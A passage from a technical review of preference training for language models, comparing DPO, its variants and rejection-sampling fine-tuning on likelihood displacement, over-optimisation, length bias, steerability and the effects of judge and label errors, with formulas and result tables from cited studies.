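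The chosen completions can also become less likely as a normal part of learning. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that many developers first run SFT on the chosen completions and use the result as the reference model. If that model matches the distribution of chosen completions, the average log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's on those completions equals minus the KL divergence of the reference model from the policy. This average starts at zero and must fall as soon as the policy changes. In their experiments, quality first improved as the average fell, then deteriorated. Stopping every run in which the chosen completions became less likely would therefore stop some good runs.

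### Training to refuse produces fewer refusals

The most worrying result in *Unintentional Unalignment* comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used DPO solely to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two completions for each unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. A judge model classified each completion as a refusal or not, and the refusal became the chosen completion. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model picked the better one.

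During training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on unseen prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, both completions were refusals, so DPO mostly trained the models to prefer one polite refusal to another. In one case, Llama's two completions both declined to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but the model wrote the email after DPO.

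The researchers then compared three remedies: adding an SFT loss on the chosen completion, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and replacing the pairs with human-labelled completions from various other models.

| Training | Chosen log-probability, Gemma | Chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 nats | −48.1 nats | Fell sharply |
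| DPO with SFT loss | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% least similar pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT loss |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering was the better of the first two remedies, even though the chosen completions still became far less likely. Most of the remaining pairs contained one refusal and one harmful answer, so the lost probability presumably went to other refusals. The direction of displacement therefore mattered more than its size. However, the filter discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when more were kept.

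When a model already behaves well, an AI judge that must pick a winner for every pair will create many of these near-identical comparisons. In this experiment, pairs of two harmful answers did the same damage as pairs of two refusals. The experiment covered only two fairly small models and had no data on ordinary requests. Razin and colleagues note that DPO's success in general instruction-following suggests that displacement is often benign there.

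### Losses that protect the chosen completion

IPO does not prevent displacement, because it sets a target for the same margin. In the refusal experiment, it lowered the chosen completions' log-probability by 73 and 66 nats. Unlike IPO, three other changes to the loss treat a fall in the chosen completion's log-probability differently from a fall in the rejected one's.

The simplest is the SFT term, which Pang and colleagues were among the first to propose in 2024:

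$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_c)$$

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh et al., 2025) criticises the method's sensitivity to α, the weight on the SFT term. The upward push on the chosen completion has a total weight of βσ(−βΔ) + α. At β = 0.1, DPO's part starts at 0.05 and shrinks as the margin Δ grows, while α stays fixed. With α = 1, the SFT term is therefore 20 times as strong at the start and soon dominates. In the paper's analysis of a chosen completion with probability 0.4 and a rejected one with probability 0.1, α = 0.1 was too weak to change DPO's behaviour, α = 1 worked well and α = 10 pulled the policy far from the reference model. The effective weight also depends on how the software averages the loss. If it divides the SFT loss by the number of tokens, α = 1 gives a 200-token completion a weight of only 0.005.

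DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen completion becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. With $\hat r$ for the implicit reward and λ for the strength of the penalty, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_c) - \hat r(y_r) - \lambda \max(0, -\hat r(y_c))\big)$$

While the penalty is active, it makes the upward push on the chosen completion 1 + λ times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one. But Cho and colleagues object that a further fall in the rejected completion's probability can still offset the penalty. At β = 0.1 and λ = 5, for example, log-ratios of −4 for the chosen completion and −29 for the rejected one give the same loss as +2 and −3.

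Their own method, bounded DPO, removes this option. In the loss, it replaces the policy's probability for the rejected completion with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y_r) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)$$

Here λ lies between 0 and 1. The mixture never falls below 1 − λ times the reference probability, however unlikely the policy makes the rejected completion. At λ = 0.5, lowering the rejected completion's probability can therefore add at most 0.69 nats to the margin, and any further increase has to come from raising the chosen completion's probability. The same bound ensures that the chosen completion keeps at least 1 − λ of its original probability (half at λ = 0.5) as long as the loss on the pair stays at or below its starting value.

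The table compares the losses for the example at the start of this section, with β = 0.1. For the SFT term, it assumes that the chosen completion starts with a log-probability of −71.

| Loss | Start (0 and 0) | Log-ratios +2 and −3 | Log-ratios −4 and −9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| IPO | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO with SFT term, α = 1 | 71.69 | 69.47 | 75.47 |
| DPOP, λ = 5 | 0.693 | 0.474 | 1.701 |
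| Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.570 | 0.872 |

All three modified losses are higher for the displaced policy than for the policy before training, while DPO and IPO give the displaced policy and the intended result the same loss. Cho and colleagues report that bounded DPO outperforms the other methods in their experiments. Their proofs cover a dataset with a single pair and a loss that never rises during training, which small batches do not guarantee. With a single pair, bounded DPO avoids displacement because its optimum, like that of SFT on one example, gives the chosen text a probability of 100%. It still needs early stopping or a modest learning rate to keep the policy close to the reference model.

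### Over-optimisation

In RLHF, a policy can exploit errors in the reward model, so its measured reward keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. DPO has no separate reward model, but the quality of its answers can fall in a similar way. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO, IPO and SLiC to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They tried seven values of β for each method and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the dataset's. As the KL divergence from the reference model increased, the win rate rose and then fell.

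A smaller β let the policy move further from the reference model and made the decline worse. Runs with a small β were often at their best a quarter of the way through the first epoch, then lost quality while their KL kept growing. At the same β, the smallest model moved much further than the larger ones and began to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO moved the policy less than DPO at a given β, and the largest IPO model showed little or no over-optimisation. IPO's finite target therefore seems to reduce over-optimisation, although it does not prevent displacement.

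The curve fits a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had found for RLHF. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and two fitted constants $a$ and $b$, it reads

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The formula peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. It had half the error of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well, so the evidence for a hump is stronger than the evidence for this particular shape. The constants depend on the model, and a developer cannot calculate the peak in advance.

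One cause of failure is that the preference pairs do not cover every possible completion. The researchers' smallest example has three possible completions and two contradictory labels, one preferring the first completion to the second and the other preferring the second to the first. A policy that produces the first two equally often minimises the DPO loss, but so does one that always produces the third, even though the data contain no information about it.

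Early stopping is the obvious remedy, but developers cannot tell from the usual training statistics when to stop. Among DPO models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between the win rate and either the loss or the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly. Developers therefore have to save checkpoints several times per epoch, generate answers from each and have them judged. If the judge also labelled the training data, this check will miss any quality that the judge cannot assess. The experiment has the same weakness to some extent, since GPT-4 judged the answers in place of human readers throughout.

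### Longer answers

Rafailov and colleagues report that Park and colleagues (2024) found answers kept getting longer during DPO training, even after the win rate had stopped improving. Preference data often favour longer answers, and DPO amplifies this bias. At every token, the model assigns some probability to ending the answer. If the chosen completions are usually longer, training can widen the margin on many pairs at once by making an early ending less likely, whatever the topic.

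Rafailov and colleagues measured how well an answer's length alone predicted its log-ratio. Length explained more of the variation in the one-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and more at high values of β than at low ones. They suggest that a policy with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference model, relies on the simplest feature that distinguishes chosen from rejected completions. A larger β therefore protects against over-optimisation but may make the policy learn more from length.

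Adding a length-correction term to the loss did not solve the wider problem. The corrected 2.8-billion-parameter model did better when the evaluation also adjusted for length, but its win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased, perhaps even more steeply. At low KL, it did worse than standard DPO.

SimPO, which Meng and colleagues proposed in 2024, builds the correction into the comparison. It uses the average log-probability per token and drops the reference model:

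$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \pi_\theta(y_c) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \pi_\theta(y_r) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and γ is the margin by which the chosen completion should lead the rejected one. This removes the length bias, since a long completion no longer gets a larger weight just because it has more tokens. It also saves the compute and memory that a second model would need. The loss still depends only on a difference, so both completions can become less likely (displacement). Without a reference model, the loss also contains no measure of how far the policy has moved, so it does not address drift.

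### Diversity and steerability

Preference training makes a model's answers less varied, and some of this is intended. It becomes a problem if the model can no longer give a different answer when a user asks for one. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse, in which the model nearly always takes one side when the prompt does not specify a view, from steerability, the model's ability to take either side on request.

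The researchers used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question belonged to one of six cultural-value dimensions. For each dimension, they trained one copy of GPT-4.1 mini towards each side, making twelve models per setting. DPO ran for three epochs of 438 preference pairs each, and every label for a given model favoured the same side. A question counted as steerable only if the model took each side when instructed to.

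Default collapse was nearly complete at every β from 0.05 to 2, but steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. (Dierking and colleagues report the inverse of DPO's β, so their larger values mean a weaker constraint.) The size of the margins may explain the difference. The modelled preference reaches 98% at a margin of 1.9 nats when β is 2, but only at 78 nats when β is 0.05. A margin of 1.9 nats multiplies the odds by seven, which can reverse a mild default but need not override an explicit instruction, whereas hardly any instruction could compensate for a margin of 78 nats.

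In a related experiment with RLHF, disagreement among the labels did little to stop models from choosing the favoured side. With a very weak KL penalty, models chose that side on 92% of new questions when all the labels agreed, and on 93% when a quarter of the labels favoured the other side. The figure fell noticeably, to 70%, only when the labels were split 55 to 45.

Multiple-choice tests may overstate the loss of steerability, at least partway through training. In the SFT experiment, some Llama-3.1 models almost never picked the opposing option when asked to, yet still argued for the opposing view in their own words. In the RLHF runs, steerability in free text depended more on the length of training than on the KL penalty, and the models with the strongest penalties were among the least steerable. Dierking and colleagues did not repeat any configuration with different random seeds, and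 real preference data are rarely as one-sided as theirs. The results show that consistent labels can make a model less steerable, but they don't establish how much steerability a typical DPO run loses.

Much of the loss was reversible. Most models that could not follow an instruction also failed to recognise which answer matched the requested view. Training the Llama-3.1 SFT models to match answers to descriptions of each view raised steerability from 0.9% to 95%, and the models still chose their trained side by default on 90% of questions. Dierking and colleagues also propose adding a penalty to the RLHF objective when the mix of views in a model's answers differs from a target set by the developer. They have tested this only in two preliminary settings.

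### Failures that RFT shares

A model can lose steerability even when it isn't trained on rejected completions. Before the repair, SFT on the favoured answers had reduced Llama-3.1's steerability from 88% to 0.9%. RFT could do the same if a judge consistently selected one side of an open question, because the SFT loss keeps raising the probability of the selected answers and has no β to weaken this effect. In a related effect of selection, models lose rare solutions over repeated rounds of RFT.

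Over-optimisation can also affect both methods. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-N selection using the same imperfect reward model, with a second model in place of human judgement to supply the true score. The true score varied with the amount of optimisation according to a different formula for each method. A small N limits how far selection moves the model, but repeated rounds or many epochs on the same winners weaken that limit. Length bias also carries over, because if a judge favours long answers, best-of-N selects them and SFT teaches the model to write them. Within a single round, however, the training data contain no answer longer than those the model sampled.

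By contrast, likelihood displacement as defined here cannot occur in RFT, because the SFT loss on the kept completions improves only if they become more likely on average. Individual kept completions can still lose probability, because they all share the same parameters. RFT also has no downward push that could squeeze probability out of other answers, but this means it cannot directly suppress a bad answer either. If a wrong solution shares most of its steps with a correct one, SFT on the correct solution may make both more likely, whereas DPO would train on the difference between them.

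## How the labelled data are built, and what label errors do

Several of the failures described so far are caused by the data. Near-identical pairs cause displacement, one-sided labels reduce steerability, and a preference for long answers makes the policy wordy. We can see how such properties arise in the preference data for Apertus 1.5, because Xu and colleagues released the full pool of scored answers as well as the final pairs.

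### From prompts to pairs

The researchers began with 259,922 prompts from the OLMo 3 data, covering chat, science, code, mathematics, safety and precise instruction following. Each of the 24 models answered every prompt once, at a temperature of 1. The judge, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, rated each of the 6.2 million completions for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. Each rating took a separate request, about 25 million in all, and a completion's final score is the mean of its four ratings. The four ratings correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.92, so they come close to measuring a single quality.

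Xu and colleagues paired the best completion for each prompt with the worst. They removed examples longer than 3,600 tokens and prompts that overlapped with their test benchmarks, which left 245,898 pairs.

| | Mean | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the chosen completion | 4.90 | 4.35 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Score of the rejected completion | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.74 |
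| Gap between them | 3.77 | 2.80 | 3.97 | 4.00 |

The largest possible gap is 4 points, so a typical pair contains a nearly perfect answer and one with the lowest possible score. The gap is at least two points in 97.9% of the pairs. To reverse the order of a pair with a two-point gap, the judge would have to be wrong by a point on both answers.

The choice among the best answers is much more sensitive to small differences in score. Five of the 24 models had average scores above 4.5, so a few hundredths of a point often decided which answer was chosen. The judge was one of the 24 models, and it wrote 21.6% of the chosen answers, more than any other. A larger Qwen model had a slightly higher average score (4.69 against 4.65) but wrote only 16.2%. The judge may give higher scores to its own style, or its answers may have earned perfect scores more often while also failing more often. Xu and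 colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out self-preference.

The chosen and rejected answers also come mostly from different models. The 12 Qwen models in the pool wrote 76% of the chosen answers, while three small models from other families wrote 73% of the rejected ones. A policy could therefore reduce the DPO loss partly by imitating the Qwen models' style, whatever the content of its answers. RFT on the chosen answers would teach the same style more directly.

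### Testing the judge

The judge can be wrong even when agreement between the four rubrics is high. Xu and colleagues tested it on three public benchmarks that give each prompt one answer known to be better and one or more known to be worse. One of them, RM-Bench, has a hard split that tests whether a judge scores answers on substance rather than style. The researchers also tested two smaller and newer Qwen models, because online DPO needs a judge fast enough to score answers during training.

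| Judge and rubric | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, easy split | RM-Bench, hard split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, helpfulness | 77.5% | 76.1% | 79.3% | 88.5% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, truthfulness | 76.0% | 75.9% | 81.6% | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, helpfulness | 79.1% | 65.5% | 78.1% | 86.0% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, helpfulness | 84.0% | 76.5% | 83.3% | 85.4% | 80.9% |

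The large judge was wrong on nearly a third of the hard split with the helpfulness rubric, but on only a fifth with the truthfulness rubric. Its accuracy with the truthfulness rubric hardly differed between the easy and hard splits. A developer can therefore reduce a judge's bias towards style by changing the rubric as well as by changing the model. Xu and colleagues chose Qwen3.6-27B with the helpfulness rubric for online training, a combination that matched or beat the much larger judge on all three benchmarks.

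All three judges did worst on precise instruction following, with accuracies of 41% to 46% (chance is below 50% because some items have several worse answers). About 15% of the Apertus pairs use this kind of prompt. A verifier can check many of these instructions, such as a word limit, exactly. However, the overall share of reversed labels is probably lower than the benchmark error rates, because most of the pairs combine a very good answer with a very bad one.

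### Why the gap can matter more than the quality

A wide gap in quality between the chosen and rejected answers makes labels more reliable, and DPO may also learn from the gap itself. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a policy can improve by training on pairs in which both answers are worse than its own, as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one. The "delta" is this difference in quality.

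Their clearest test used the number of sections with bold headings in an answer, which a program can count. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model that produced an average of 5.9 such sections per answer.

| Training | Bold sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
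| DPO, 3 sections preferred to another 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the number of headings in its training data. DPO followed the difference between the two answers in each pair and went far beyond either one, until nearly every word became a heading. The two control runs show that the direction of the preference caused the increase. RFT cannot learn from this difference because it discards the worse answer. The result also shows that DPO can strongly amplify a small, consistent difference, including one that a judge rewards by mistake.

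The effect on general quality was smaller. Geng and colleagues removed the stronger models' answers from the UltraFeedback dataset and trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama chat model on the rest. SFT on the chosen answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. In another test, they used DPO to train the same model to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller Llama model. This raised the average to 64.3, although no chosen answer was better than what the model could already write.

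In a larger experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data of *Tulu 3*. The original recipe uses answers from strong models and judgements from GPT-4o, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues used no judge and always preferred the answer of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to that of a Qwen model half its size. The SFT model they started from averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Training on the original data raised the average to 63.0, and training on the Qwen data raised it to 63.4. Even when the model that wrote the preferred answers scored 11 points below the policy, the average rose by 2.1 points.

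They then built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen models. Performance rose with the average gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. If this threshold holds for other data and judges, the Apertus gap of 3.77 is far wider than necessary. But Xu and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of pairing rules in which pairing the best response with the worst performed best.

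Two of the 21 datasets made the policy worse. Their chosen answers came from the largest Qwen model (72 billion parameters), and their rejected answers came from models with 32 or 14 billion. During training, both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely. Geng and colleagues suspect that this displacement is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the policy's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

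They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple linear classifier. Its accuracy depends only on the cosine similarity, α, between its parameter vector and the correct one. A student classifier trains to prefer the labels of a better teacher (c) to those of a worse one (r), which moves it in the direction of the difference between the teachers' vectors. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the part of this difference that points in the correct direction is

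$$\alpha_c - \alpha_r$$

This is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better, even if both teachers are poor. For example, teachers with similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 have accuracies of 60% and 53%, but the difference between them can still improve a student that is right 70% of the time. The rest of the difference is the teachers' errors. The proof requires that these errors do not reinforce the student's own too strongly and that training stops before the student learns them. Independent errors rarely align in a space with many dimensions, but language models trained on similar text may well share mistakes.

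Open recipes have adopted the idea. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that pairs made by preferring a strong model's response to a weak model's and pairs judged by GPT improved different benchmarks, so the final recipe combines them. The GPT-judged pairs, which were also designed to keep a gap in quality, clearly outperformed OLMo 2's preference data.

The effect is not always large. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, a study from October 2026, training on datasets that each used one fixed pair of models to write the answers changed average benchmark scores by between −0.14% and +0.82% across several experiments. Results were also weak when the policy was the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model for which the original dataset was designed. A difference in average quality between two models may therefore not be enough alone to produce a large gain. Geng and colleagues also leave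 open which properties of the difference matter besides its size.

### Fresh answers from the policy

The Apertus pool and the Qwen pairs consist of answers that other models generated before training. Online DPO instead samples answers from the current policy at every step and has a judge or verifier label them. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares offline and online DPO with a semi-online version, which updates the answer-generating copy of the model only every $s$ training steps. A small $s$ keeps the answers close to what the current policy would produce, while a large one lets the developer generate many answers in parallel.

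All the runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The offline runs also used this model's own answers, sampled before training began, so the comparison largely separates the effect of the answers' age from the effect of which model wrote them. For mathematics, a verifier labelled the solutions, and each pair combined a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. For general requests, a reward model scored the answers, and each pair combined the best with the worst. GPT-4o judged the answers on the two chat benchmarks in the table.

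| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | not tested | 58.5% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

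Fresh answers helped considerably, but the model writing them did not have to be updated at every step. In mathematics, updating it every 100 steps worked as well, given standard errors of more than one point. Online DPO and GRPO also performed similarly, although DPO trained on only one pair per prompt. When Lanchantin and colleagues paired every correct solution with every incorrect one, the results changed little. All these results come from one starting model.

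DPO training often diverged suddenly. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced the problem by changing epsilon, a small constant in Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. Adam divides the running average of each parameter's gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients plus epsilon. If a parameter's gradient stays near $10^{-6}$, the parameter moves at 99% of full speed with an epsilon of $10^{-8}$, but at only 1% with $10^{-4}$, the value in the mathematics runs. A parameter with a gradient of $10^{-2}$ moves at 99% of full speed or more with either value.

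With a very small epsilon, Adam takes nearly full-sized steps even when the gradient is close to zero and mostly noise. This may affect DPO especially, because the weight DPO gives each pair's gradient shrinks as the margin grows, and Adam can scale the shrunken gradients back up. A larger epsilon slows learning, but the developer can compensate with a higher learning rate or looser gradient clipping.

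The mathematics runs had a second kind of instability when the reference model stayed fixed while the policy changed. Answers could become very short, and validation reward fell. Short solutions were more often correct early in training, so the labels favoured short answers as well as correct ones. Updating the reference model along with the policy prevented the collapse.

### Offline, online and mixed pairs in Apertus

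Xu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their 8B and 70B models. Their mixture added 256 offline pairs to each step of online training. The 8B runs started from an SFT checkpoint, and the 70B runs started from a checkpoint already trained with reinforcement learning. The last column gives the share of degenerate answers, such as endless repetition.

| Training | 8B, development benchmarks | 8B, held-out benchmarks | 70B, all benchmarks | 70B, tokens per answer | 70B, degenerate answers |
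|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 51.4 | 49.3 | 54.0 | 253 | 10.6% |
| Offline | 54.0 | 50.8 | 56.1 | 501 | 10.6% |
| Online | 54.6 | 52.0 | 55.5 | 231 | 2.2% |
| Mixture | 55.5 | 53.8 | 55.6 | 242 | 1.1% |
| Offline, then online | 55.4 | 53.5 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Online training beat offline training by much less here than in the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, and at 70B the lead disappeared. One likely reason is that the offline answers came from a pool that included models far stronger than the policy, so they contained things the policy could not have written itself. The two kinds of training also used different judges, rubrics and loss scalings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using fresh answers instead of old ones.

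The 70B averages obscure a trade-off between chat and instruction following. Offline training doubled the length of the answers and raised the chat score from 19.5 to 39.5, but instruction following fell from 88.5 to 84.1. Online training kept instruction following at 88.5 and removed most of the degenerate answers, but it raised the chat score by less than five points. In an earlier test on the previous 70B model, the online settings that suited the 8B model shortened answers from 280 to 160 tokens and reduced the coding score from 60.5 to 44.3.

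The final 70B recipe therefore uses offline DPO to restore answer length, followed by online DPO. Together, the two stages raised the development average from 55.3 to 61.2 on a later version of the benchmark suite and cut degenerate answers to 3.3%. At 8B, Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on their four final SFT checkpoints and found that the mixture no longer had an advantage, so they used online DPO alone.

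When online training draws every candidate from the policy, a judge that prefers its own answers cannot pick them, but it can still favour answers that resemble them. The same applies to RFT on the policy's own samples.

### A wrong label in each method

The answers about autumn leaves show how a judge's mistakes affect the two methods. The correct scores are 4.8 for the clear explanation, 4.1 for the long one, 2.9 for the vague one and 1.2 for the one that blames frost. In the table, RFT is assumed to keep the highest-scoring answer, and DPO to pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

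| Judge's mistake | RFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the frost answer 4.9 | Imitates the frost answer | Prefers the frost answer to the vague one |
| Scores the clear explanation 1.0 | Imitates the long explanation | Prefers the long explanation to the clear one |
| Makes both mistakes | Imitates the frost answer | Prefers the frost answer to the clear explanation |

An overrated bad answer harms both methods. An underrated good answer has little effect on RFT if another good one is available, but DPO lowers its probability. In the second row, the two explanations have the same content, so DPO also trains the model on a misleading preference about length.

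How a verifier's mistakes affect each method depends on the difficulty of the prompt. Suppose the verifier passes 5% of wrong solutions, perhaps because they reach the right answer by luck, and fails 10% of correct ones, perhaps because it treats 2/4 and 1/2 as different answers.

| Model's true success rate | Wrong solutions among those that pass | Correct solutions among those that fail |
|---|---|---|
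| 90% | 0.6% | 48.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 9.5% |
| 5% | 51.4% | 0.6% |

On hard prompts, half of the solutions that pass are wrong, and both methods train the policy to produce them. On easy prompts, half of the solutions that fail are correct. RFT discards these, but DPO lowers their probability. Lanchantin and colleagues used a mathematical checking tool rather than exact text matching, which reduces the number of correct solutions marked as failures.

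DPO's weighting makes reversed pairs more influential as training continues. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has learned to separate good answers from bad ones by 20 nats. The weight βσ(−βΔ) is then 0.012 for a correctly labelled pair and 0.088 for a reversed one, whose margin is −20. If one pair in ten is reversed, the reversed pairs supply 45% of the total weight. Early stopping therefore limits both over-optimisation and the effect of label errors.

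### Random errors

Moderate disagreement about the labels seems to do little damage. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their best dataset, and it agreed with their rule of preferring the larger model's response on 80.5% of the pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, against 63.4 with the rule, although results differed on one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. In the RLHF experiments by Dierking and colleagues, contrary labels in a quarter of the cases also barely changed which side the models took.

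Reversing every label made the Llama model worse in the experiment where it learned to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model. Its average score was 63.9 before training, 64.3 after training with the labels in the right order, and 63.2 after training with all of them reversed. The difference may be small partly because the two models' answers were similar, and the result does not show what reversed labels would do in pairs whose answers differ as much as those in Apertus.

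Public datasets contain many disputed labels. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, checked five of them with an independent reward model. In four, including the *Tulu 3* preference data and UltraFeedback, the reward model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70% to 80% of the pairs. The percentage was higher in the fifth dataset, which contains only code, perhaps because errors in code are easier to see.

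The reward model also makes mistakes, so its 20% to 30% disagreement with the labels may overstate how many of them are wrong. If it is right 85% of the time and its errors are independent of the dataset's, 75% agreement implies that about 86% of the labels are correct. Some disputed pairs also contain two nearly identical answers, so neither order is clearly wrong.

Djuhera and colleagues then built a cleaner dataset, UltraMix, from all five sources. The first version kept a pair only if the prompt was well written, the reward model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one, and the chosen answer met a minimum score. Later versions restored some of the mathematics, code and general questions that these filters had removed.

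| Preference data | Average for Llama-3.1-8B | Average for Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| *Tulu 3* preference data | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The final version had the best average on all eight models in the study, with 30% fewer pairs than the *Tulu 3* data. But the strict filters alone improved the Llama model by only 0.2 points, and most of the improvement came after the researchers corrected the balance of tasks. Since the filters also selected for prompt quality and high scores, the experiment cannot show how much removing wrong labels helped.

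A developer can also change the loss. Conservative DPO assumes that a share ε of the labels is reversed and trains on a mixture of both orders:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

Each pair then has a finite target margin, as it does when raters split their vote. With β = 0.1 and ε = 10%, the target is 22 nats. A finite target limits how far training moves the policy to fit any single label, including a wrong one. The soft labels in *Constitutional AI* work similarly, but they use the judge's own probabilities instead of a fixed ε.

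Another version, robust DPO, subtracts the loss for the reversed order instead of adding it:

$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If labels are reversed at random with probability ε, the average of this loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on correct labels. Dividing by 1 − 2ε also magnifies the noise, by a factor of 1.25 at ε = 10% and 2.5 at ε = 30%. Both formulas require an estimate of ε and assume that errors are equally likely on every pair.

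### Consistent errors

An AI judge's mistakes rarely fit that assumption. If a judge prefers long answers, it errs mainly on pairs where the worse answer is longer. More data do not average these errors out, and asking the same judge again will mostly reproduce them.

Lanchantin and colleagues found that answers grew steadily longer during online and semi-online training on general requests, because the policy learned from a reward model that tended to score longer answers higher. They left the loss unchanged but selected checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward. Their chat benchmarks also controlled for length or style, so longer answers alone do not explain the gains there.

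The same online DPO training, with the reward model and general requests alone, lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on general requests and mathematics together, with the reward model for the general requests and the verifier for the mathematics, gave 57.3% and a slightly better result on AlpacaEval than general requests alone. When the model trained on the two in sequence, its MATH-500 accuracy was 33.3% with mathematics first and 54.7% with general requests first.

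Length bias can enter the data without any judge. In the unfiltered OLMo 3 data, the difference in length between the two answers in a pair was 538 tokens at the 80th percentile for GPT-judged pairs, and 564 for pairs made by preferring a strong model's answer to a weak one's. Replacing the judge would not have removed the bias, so the developers controlled length when they built the pairs. *Olmo 3* reports that this made the model's answers much shorter and lowered its benchmark scores after DPO, but led to a better model after the later reinforcement-learning stage.

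## What direct comparisons and combined pipelines show

Several studies have trained the same starting model both by fine-tuning it on its own selected completions and by DPO, and their results differ on which works better. Much of the difference comes from the source of the labels, and some from how thoroughly the researchers tuned hyperparameters.

### Questions the model already answers

In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) trained a small model on questions it had answered correctly in all eight attempts. Because all of these completions pass the verifier, they had a judge compare each pair of completions for a question and ranked the completions by number of wins. DPO used the top completion as chosen and the bottom one as rejected. The SFT baseline imitated correct completions without ranking them, so it amounts to one round of RFT.

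The model was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which also acted as the judge, and the task was to add and subtract a chain of large numbers. Training problems had three to six numbers of three to six digits, and test problems had six to ten numbers of six to ten digits. The researchers searched over learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of epochs for both methods, and over five values of β for DPO.

| Training | Correct on a single attempt | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
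|---|---|---|
| None | 10.63% | 51.50% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 5.06% | 26.00% |
| DPO, β = 0.3 | 6.50% | 31.00% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 8.75% | 38.00% |
| DPO, β = 2 | 12.81% | 52.00% |
| DPO, β = 5 | 13.56% | 53.00% |
| RFT | 14.62% | 51.00% |

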